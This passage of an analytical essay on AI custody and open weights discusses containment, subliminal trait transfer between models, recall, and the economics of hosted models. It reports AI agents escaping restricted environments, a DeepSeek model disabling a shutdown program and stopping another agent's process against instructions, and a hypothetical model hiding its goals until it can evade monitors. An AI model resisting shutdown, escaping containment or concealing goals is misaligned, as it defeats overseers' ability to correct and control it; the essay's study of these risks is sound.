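OpenAI's exercise suggests that containment depends on how secure the software around the model is. Its agents used previously unknown flaws to escape restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is reassuring about the agents it tested, but more capable ones may find other routes. Limits on outgoing data that slow down a thief would also slow down a model trying to copy itself, giving the developer more time to notice.

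### What later models can inherit

Before recalling a faulty model, a developer may have used it to train the next one. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from outputs unrelated to that trait. (*Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.) They told a teacher model to love owls and asked it to write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. Misalignment could pass the same way through numbers, code or written reasoning, even after the researchers had filtered out explicit signs of it.

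The owl preference passed between models with the same base, meaning the same starting weights, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Let Δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J measures how the output responds to each weight.

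If training reduces the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, one step moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that step with Δ is a positive multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student tends to move in the teacher's direction whatever the prompt is about. The argument doesn't apply if the two models have different bases, because the same change in weights may then have a different effect.

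Later experiments extended the finding to more complicated traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models a trait and trained student models with the same base on unrelated material. This material was only number sequences for the first two traits in the table, and answers to ordinary instructions for letter counting.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
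|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in French when the prompt has a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with a male name |
| Tries to cheat in a chess game it can't otherwise win | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before this training |
| Counts letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before this training |

The French result is the most worrying for a developer looking for inherited faults. The student acquired the behavior and the condition that triggers it without seeing either in its training data. A developer that tested the student without female names would have missed the behavior. The researchers chose this trait as a harmless stand-in for faults such as secret loyalty to a person or government, which are harder to create and measure. They have not shown that those faults are also inherited.

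The French and chess students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words or numbers, not just from its finished text. With finished text alone, passing on the French trait took 50 times as much data, and the trait never appeared in more than 17 per cent of answers to prompts with female names. Rivals usually can't get such probabilities through an API.

A rival also usually builds on a different base model. Dubiński and colleagues found that letter counting did not pass from a Qwen model to Nvidia's Nemotron, although Nemotron could learn the skill when taught it directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

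Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. They tested small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. When students learned from numbers, the animal preference passed in every kind of pairing, but usually more weakly than between models with the same base. Among Pythia models with identical bases, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, with a median increase among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent of students did, with a median increase among them of 0.8 points.

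A different base model gave less protection when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In those experiments, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a base did not consistently help it pass. Tang and colleagues mostly used very small models and simple preferences, so their results may not apply to a frontier model with a dangerous fault. But the results show that a different base doesn't guarantee protection.

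A model that a rival trains on the answers of a developer's model is therefore less likely to inherit a hidden disposition than the developer's own next model. It could still learn a visible fault from those answers, as Kimi K3 may have learned to call itself Claude. If someone steals the weights, their copy has all of the original's faults, hidden and visible.

A developer can also pass on an old model's misalignment without using anything that model wrote. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), student models wrote their own answers to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher only scored them. The students still became misaligned, more strongly than when they copied the teacher's answers. Removing suspicious text from the training data would not have helped, because the misalignment came through the scores.

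The same study found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on good examples from almost any subject and task, or learning from an aligned teacher, largely restored the models' alignment. But the researchers had created the misalignment deliberately with narrow training, and they knew it was there. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be harder to remove, and a developer that hasn't found it can't tell whether it is gone.

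Testing for the original fault may also miss what the student inherited. In experiments with colour preferences, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student could acquire a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own. A developer that recalls a misaligned model should trace every later model that trained on its outputs or scores, and test those models for more than the original fault. It may have to retrain some from an earlier version. Hosting helps here only if the developer kept good training records.

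Anthropic's recent models suggest that faults don't have to accumulate. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a new test, and Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it. Its review doesn't establish how much the newer models inherited from older ones rather than learned separately.

### If the first serious failure is decisive

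Recall also works only if somebody can still order it after the failure. Suppose a model has goals of its own, understands that its developer would switch it off for revealing them, and can plan far ahead. It then has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. The developer would see months of good behavior and then lose control of the model at its first failure. Cutting D from a month to an hour would not help, because the decisive harm would come before even an hour had passed.

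The usual reply is that smaller failures would come first. To avoid detection, a model would have to hide its goals almost perfectly across many copies and an enormous number of conversations. Earlier versions with the same tendency but less skill would probably reveal their goals. A developer that recognised the pattern could stop before building a model capable of a decisive failure.

The incidents of 2026 support part of this reply, since contained failures gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a warning and time to respond. Claude's failures did limited damage and left long records, and they led Anthropic to change its training and monitoring. OpenAI stopped training after a research model gained only limited internet access.

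However, people found these failures partly because the models made little effort to hide them. A patient model that concealed its goals would not appear on this list, so the lack of such cases is weak evidence that none exists. The warnings were also easy to miss or misread. One went unnoticed for months, and Anthropic at first blamed the others mainly on operations. A developer might also fix the recklessness it can see and leave a different, better hidden fault in place.

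The number of warnings matters less if the monitors keep making the same mistake. Suppose a disposition causes ten minor failures before a serious one, and a monitor has a 30 per cent chance of catching each. If these chances are independent, the developer has a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the same persuasive reasoning fools the monitor every time, the chance could stay close to 30 per cent. And if the model avoids minor failures altogether, there is nothing to catch. (These numbers are invented.)

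The usefulness of recall therefore depends on the kind of misalignment. Recall helps against careless or overeager models because they tend to fail in small ways first. If a model waits for a decisive opportunity, developers have to rely on training, tests and containment before that opportunity comes.

### A misaligned open-weight model

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, an updated model. Fangcun asked it to solve a series of mathematics problems on a simulated computer and warned that requesting the next problem would start a shutdown program. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the program in 39 per cent of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent.

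This isn't strong evidence that the model wants to survive. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, the researchers cautioned against concluding that it was consciously trying to avoid shutdown. It may have prioritised finishing its task. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free memory, despite being told to leave it alone. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, but the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

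Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API, where DeepSeek hosts the model and could add the instruction to allow shutdown to every request, replace the model or withdraw it. DeepSeek couldn't do any of this to copies of the weights that people had downloaded. If only half of all use went through hosts that added the instruction, the model would still disable the program in about 20 per cent of similar situations.

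The people running an open-weight model can fix it themselves, and most have good reason to. A company doesn't want its agents to ignore a shutdown, so it will probably install a corrected version if it hears about the fault and the new version works with its software. But some operators won't update, and if the fault could cause a catastrophe, a few uncorrected copies might be enough to cause one.

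Open weights also make it easier for a hidden fault to spread. Anyone who has them can use the model as a teacher, read its probabilities, and train a student from the same base. Subliminal learning has worked best under these conditions. A developer that later found the fault could publish a corrected model and a warning, but it would have no complete list of the models that had already learned from the old one.

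## What custody earns and whether its profits cost time

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it if it proves faulty, and can also charge for every use. A company can sincerely want the ability to withdraw a model and still depend on those charges for nearly all its income.

### Why a single seller can charge more

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable servers can sell access to the model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes firms such as Groq and Together AI that do this with models other companies trained. If one of these firms spends $1 on computing to process a million tokens (word fragments) and charges $3, a competitor can offer the same model for $2, and another for $1.50. The price ends up not far above $1, and it doesn't have to cover the cost of training because these firms didn't pay for it.

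A hosted model has one seller, or a few that sell it on the developer's terms, as Amazon does with Claude. The developer earns money from per-token fees, subscriptions, and customisation charges, according to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*. Nobody can undercut the developer on the same model, but customers can leave for a different one if the price rises too far. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can therefore set the price without winning much of the market.

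The replacement lag L therefore limits both the developer's income and the value of a recall. While no equivalent exists, a recall takes an ability away from people who would misuse it, and the developer can charge well above cost to people who need it. Both advantages should shrink once an equivalent appears.

Two pricing decisions fit this account. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI cut o3's API price by 80 per cent. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Sonnet's standard price. Moonshot was the only seller at first because it published the weights later.

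Prices have fallen across the whole market. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that in May 2024 competition took over from technology in speeding the fall. Du also measures market concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly would score 10,000, two equal companies 5,000, and five equal companies 2,000. The market's score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years.

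### What customers still pay for

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that sells software developers access to many models. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reports the average prices they found for May to September 2025, which were $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Closed models therefore cost about eight times as much, though the November draft of Nagle and Yue's paper gives a ratio of six. The cloud company Vercel reports on its own similar service in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, relays Vercel's figures for September.

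| Source | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter | 2025 | 20% | Under 5% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, relayed by Banyan Hill | September 2026 | 71% | 23% |

The shares imply that a closed token cost about six times as much as an open one in July 2026 and about eight times as much in September. Customers moved a great deal of work to open models, but the price gap did not close. These figures are rough, because Vercel's spending numbers are unaudited estimates that value every request at the list price, and the newsletter may count open models differently from Vercel's July report. OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the market.

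In July Anthropic took 65 per cent of the spending on Vercel's service with 30 per cent of the tokens. Vercel thinks customers first decide how good a model they need for a task, then look for the cheapest one that is good enough. This explains how DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens for programming while Anthropic collected more than four fifths of the money. *State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also finds only a weak link between a model's price and its use. Vercel (2026) reported that closed frontier prices rose about 12 per cent per token in June, even as open models gained volume.

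Nagle and Yue found that customers often paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on tests. They estimate that customers would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 if everyone had switched in such cases. The cost of rebuilding software around a new model, trust in a brand, or wariness of foreign developers could explain this, but Nagle and Yue can't separate these causes with their data.

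The tests may also miss something customers notice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may score above Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which signed the open-weights letter of July 2026, as did Vercel and Andreessen Horowitz. The savings estimate deserves more suspicion than their evidence that customers keep paying for closed models, because only the estimate helps the cause of open weights.

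Custody's commercial advantage lasts longer than its safety advantage. Once an open equivalent of a hosted model appears, a ransomware gang that loses its account can switch to it the same day, while ordinary customers may keep paying for the hosted model for months.

### Revenue and losses

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing but allow unaudited figures for part of a year, so the 2026 numbers should count as unaudited. Anthropic's figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI's come from The Economist, as summarised in Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*.

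| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.59bn | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, operating loss in 2025 | $8.06bn | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, revenue January–September 2026 | $33.24bn | Unaudited |
| Anthropic, operating loss January–September 2026 | $1.26bn | Unaudited, sum of two periods |
| OpenAI, revenue in 2025 | $13bn | Press report, unaudited |
| OpenAI, revenue in 2026 | $35bn | Forecast |

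The two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI leaves out the share it passes to intermediaries. Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the nine months, but most of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which have little to do with selling access to Claude.

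Custody has brought Anthropic a lot of revenue but not a steady profit. Anthropic earned $974 million from operations in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $567 million in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth also slowed. Sacra, a private research company, calculates that revenue was 2.08 times spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. That spending includes research as well as serving customers, so the ratio understates what Anthropic earns on each request.

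### Who signed the letter and what they sell

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a Microsoft letter that Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but still opposes restrictions. It argues that closed models can suffer break-ins, misuse and faults that outsiders can't detect, whereas many people can inspect an open model. It also argues that open weights promote competition and help customers avoid depending on one supplier.

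Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI signed within days, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position. This pattern fits the first signatories well but fits Google and OpenAI poorly.

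| Party | Main product | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Open models strengthen security, and the world needs closed ones too |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | No premature restrictions on open weights |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI | Hosting of open models | Signed the letter |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Signed the letter, but wants a national framework for assessing new models |
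| Anthropic | Access to closed models | No ban, but mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models |

Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains whenever somebody runs another one, whoever made it. Fortune (2026) quotes Huang's claim that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity. That claim suits Nvidia's commercial interests, just as Anthropic's warnings suit its own. The Next Web quotes one critic who says Anthropic is reluctant about open weights because they compete "with their corporate economic strategy".

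In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese open weights would protect American companies from competition, but says this was never his goal. He agrees with much of the letter, including that open weights strengthen competition, but disputes its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He wants tests before release to settle that question, which would be a reasonable position even for someone with no commercial interest. Huang's point about inspection is also reasonable, since Hugging Face could run an open model on its own machines when closed ones refused to help.

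### A test by conduct

A developer that hosts a model for profit can still switch it off, but the profit motive helps predict whether it will, especially when a recall would be expensive. Fable 5 accounted for 13.2 per cent of all spending on Vercel's service in July, about a fifth of what was spent there on Anthropic's models. If it also made up a fifth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, it brought in about $37 million a day. A recall would cost less than that per day, because some customers would move to other Claude models, but each day spent deliberating could still be worth millions.

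The June suspension provides some reassurance. When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume on Vercel's service was almost exactly what it had been before. Nine in ten of the teams using it were new, but this is weak evidence that the first customers had left for good, because the model had been on sale for only three days before the suspension.

Since outsiders can't observe motives, they can look at what companies give up. If an act sacrifices revenue to reduce a danger, it counts towards a safety motive. If it only protects revenue, it counts against one. How much an act counts depends on how differently the two kinds of company would behave. Suppose a company that puts safety first would restrict a release 60 per cent of the time in some situation, and one that cares only about revenue would do so 20 per cent of the time. Seeing the restriction triples the odds that the company puts safety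 first, so an observer who began at even odds should move to 75 per cent. If both kinds of company would make the same choice equally often, the observer learns nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

| Decision | Effect on revenue | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected partners | Gives up general sales for nine weeks | Safety, though the publicity was valuable |
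| OpenAI pauses training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Delays new products | Safety, or fear of liability |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon some military uses of Claude | Loses government business | Principle, though not about recall |
| OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models with their outputs | Protects sales | Revenue |
| Anthropic and OpenAI block distillation | Protects sales and lengthens L | Either |
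| Anthropic weakens its pledge to pause | Protects its competitive position | Either, but mostly revenue |
| OpenAI withholds details of GPT-4 | Makes copying harder | Both, by its own account |

The ban on competing models is the clearest commercial case because it depends on whether a new model competes with the company's products, whereas a safety rule would depend on what the model could do. OpenAI's ban covers a harmless chatbot that competes with ChatGPT but not a dangerous tool that competes with nothing OpenAI sells, though other rules might prohibit that tool. Enforcing the ban may still slow the spread of dangerous abilities as a side effect.

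Anthropic's pledge is harder to judge. The company used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One can reasonably defend this on safety grounds, because if one developer stops and an equally capable, less careful rival carries on, the world gains little time and the careful developer loses influence. But a company that cared only about revenue would make the same change and give the same reason.

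The new condition may also rarely be met. On Epoch AI's index, the median leader stays in first place for about seven weeks, so under a strict reading of "significant", Anthropic would usually not have to pause. The new promise gives outsiders much less reason than the old one did to expect a pause when pausing would hurt the company.

OpenAI has openly given mixed motives for its secrecy. In March 2023, its technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would become more important later. When OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, it again cited competitive advantage, along with user experience and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of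 trouble. These statements concern secrecy about methods, and a company could host a model while publishing how it made it. The secrecy probably lengthened L somewhat, but safety was at best one of several reasons for it.

Support for regulation also fits both motives. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill with independent tests every six months and penalties that the state could seek in court, while OpenAI endorsed a version with neither. The stricter version would raise Anthropic's own costs, which fits a safety motive. It also fits a commercial one, because it would raise smaller competitors' costs too, and a company that already tests its models heavily has less to fear from it.

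### Whether the profits speed up the danger

Custody could save months after a model's release, but the profits it promises could lose as many months beforehand by speeding up development. If developers expect to sell access well above the cost of computing, they can raise money for more chips and researchers, and the next dangerous ability arrives sooner. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* observes that spending on chips, power and data centres rests on the assumption that models will earn attractive returns. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That total is 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and it could hardly have committed to so much if it expected to sell Claude at cost.

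According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work.

Dean Ball of OpenAI claims that open weights slow investment. He dislikes the prospect of a world dominated by them, but someone who wants more time could accept his claim and welcome open weights for that reason. Interconnects similarly predicts that developers of open models may not have the revenue to keep paying for ever larger ones.

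If progress becomes faster by a fraction g, a capability due in T months arrives after T ÷ (1 + g) months, so society loses T × g ÷ (1 + g) months. With an assumed g of 10 per cent and T of 24 months, the capability arrives after 21.8 months, 2.2 months early.

| Speed-up (invented) | Months lost, capability due in 24 months | Months lost, capability due in 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 5.5 |
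| 25% | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 20.0 |

Suppose the developer hosts the new model and an open equivalent follows five months later. Without custody, the developer would publish at once and everyone would have the capability in month 24. If the profits from custody speed up progress by 10 per cent, the developer has the capability in month 21.8 and everyone has it in month 26.8, so custody still delays wide access by 2.8 months. That gain disappears if the speed-up reaches 26 per cent. It also disappears at a 10 per cent speed-up if the capability was due in 55 months instead of 24, because a longer horizon increases the time lost to faster progress but leaves the five-month lag unchanged.

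Recall adds to the benefits of custody only if the developer uses it. In the invented misuse example, harm accrues at one unit a month and a recall averts 5.9 units. A model that arrives 2.2 months early adds about 2.2 units, so the developer would have to recall a harmful model at least 37 per cent of the time to offset the earlier arrival. In the misaligned disposition example, where a recall averts 21.1 units, 10 per cent would be enough. These thresholds leave out the lag's value to defenders and the misalignment research that people could have finished in the lost months.

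It is doubtful that custody causes a speed-up of this size, because companies with other income also pay for development. Patience notes that Meta, which makes its money elsewhere, released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 and published the weights of another model three days later, while earning nothing directly from either. If custody became less profitable, Meta and the Chinese developers would keep developing models, and chip makers would have a reason to help them.

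Openness can speed up development too. The letter itself says that open weights will spur innovation, and competition from open models may push closed developers to release sooner. Cloutier and colleagues count an average of 51 days between new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the current period, down from 213 days in the period that ended in 2024. Rivalry between the two companies alone could explain the faster releases, but they show that high revenue and strong competition can exist together.

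One episode also counts slightly against Ball's claim. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, investors sold shares tied to AI spending, but the shares soon recovered, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Share prices are only an indirect sign of what companies invest, and investment could still fall if developers had to keep their prices down for longer. Nobody has measured how much custody changes the pace of development. It probably speeds it up somewhat, since Anthropic spends most of its revenue on computing, but the 10 per cent figure is only an illustration.

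### Few custodians and an agreed slowdown

Custody might make up for the lost time if it made a collective slowdown possible. An agreement to slow down has to include everyone who can build a frontier model, and a few companies can negotiate and monitor one another more easily than many can. If each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 66 per cent with four companies and 12 per cent with twenty. Publishing frontier weights increases the number of parties who must agree, because anyone with enough computing power can continue training from those weights.

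Some of the people involved want such an agreement. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed by early August. The signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the means to slow down but do not promise to do so.

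An agreement to slow down would also look a lot like a cartel. Companies that jointly delay new products can keep charging high prices for old ones, so the conduct test can't distinguish a safety motive from a commercial one. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that leading developers already want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including distillation. The paper proposes granting this protection only to developers that regularly publish capable open-weight models after independent risk tests. That condition would restrain their market power but also shorten L for the abilities they published.

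Chinese developers would have to join as well, or the slowdown would last only until they caught up. Catching up could take longer than the usual few months, because developers who learn from the leaders' outputs would have less to learn from. But a slowdown that depends on this is fragile, since one of those developers may make progress independently.

According to the open-weights letter, relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves a few providers in control of critical technology. Control within a provider can also be concentrated. Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single share, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, although a separate trust elects most of the board. Large customers also have leverage. Five supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and any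 of them could object to a recall that broke its products.

Governments can also pressure a custodian. The order of June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Axios reports that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company four months earlier, after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Custody helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon, because a military with its own copy of the weights would not have needed permission. But a government that can punish a refusal can also secretly demand compliance, and customers of a hosted model might never learn that its behavior had changed. People running a downloaded copy at least know that nobody has altered it remotely.

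This objection applies more to the slowdown than to recall. Fifty companies could each host their own models and withdraw a faulty one, so recall doesn't require a concentrated market. Hosting would work less well against misuse in such a market, because customers would have more places to go, but no single company or government would control most of the supply. A slowdown by agreement is easiest with very few developers, and those developers would gain most from keeping others out.
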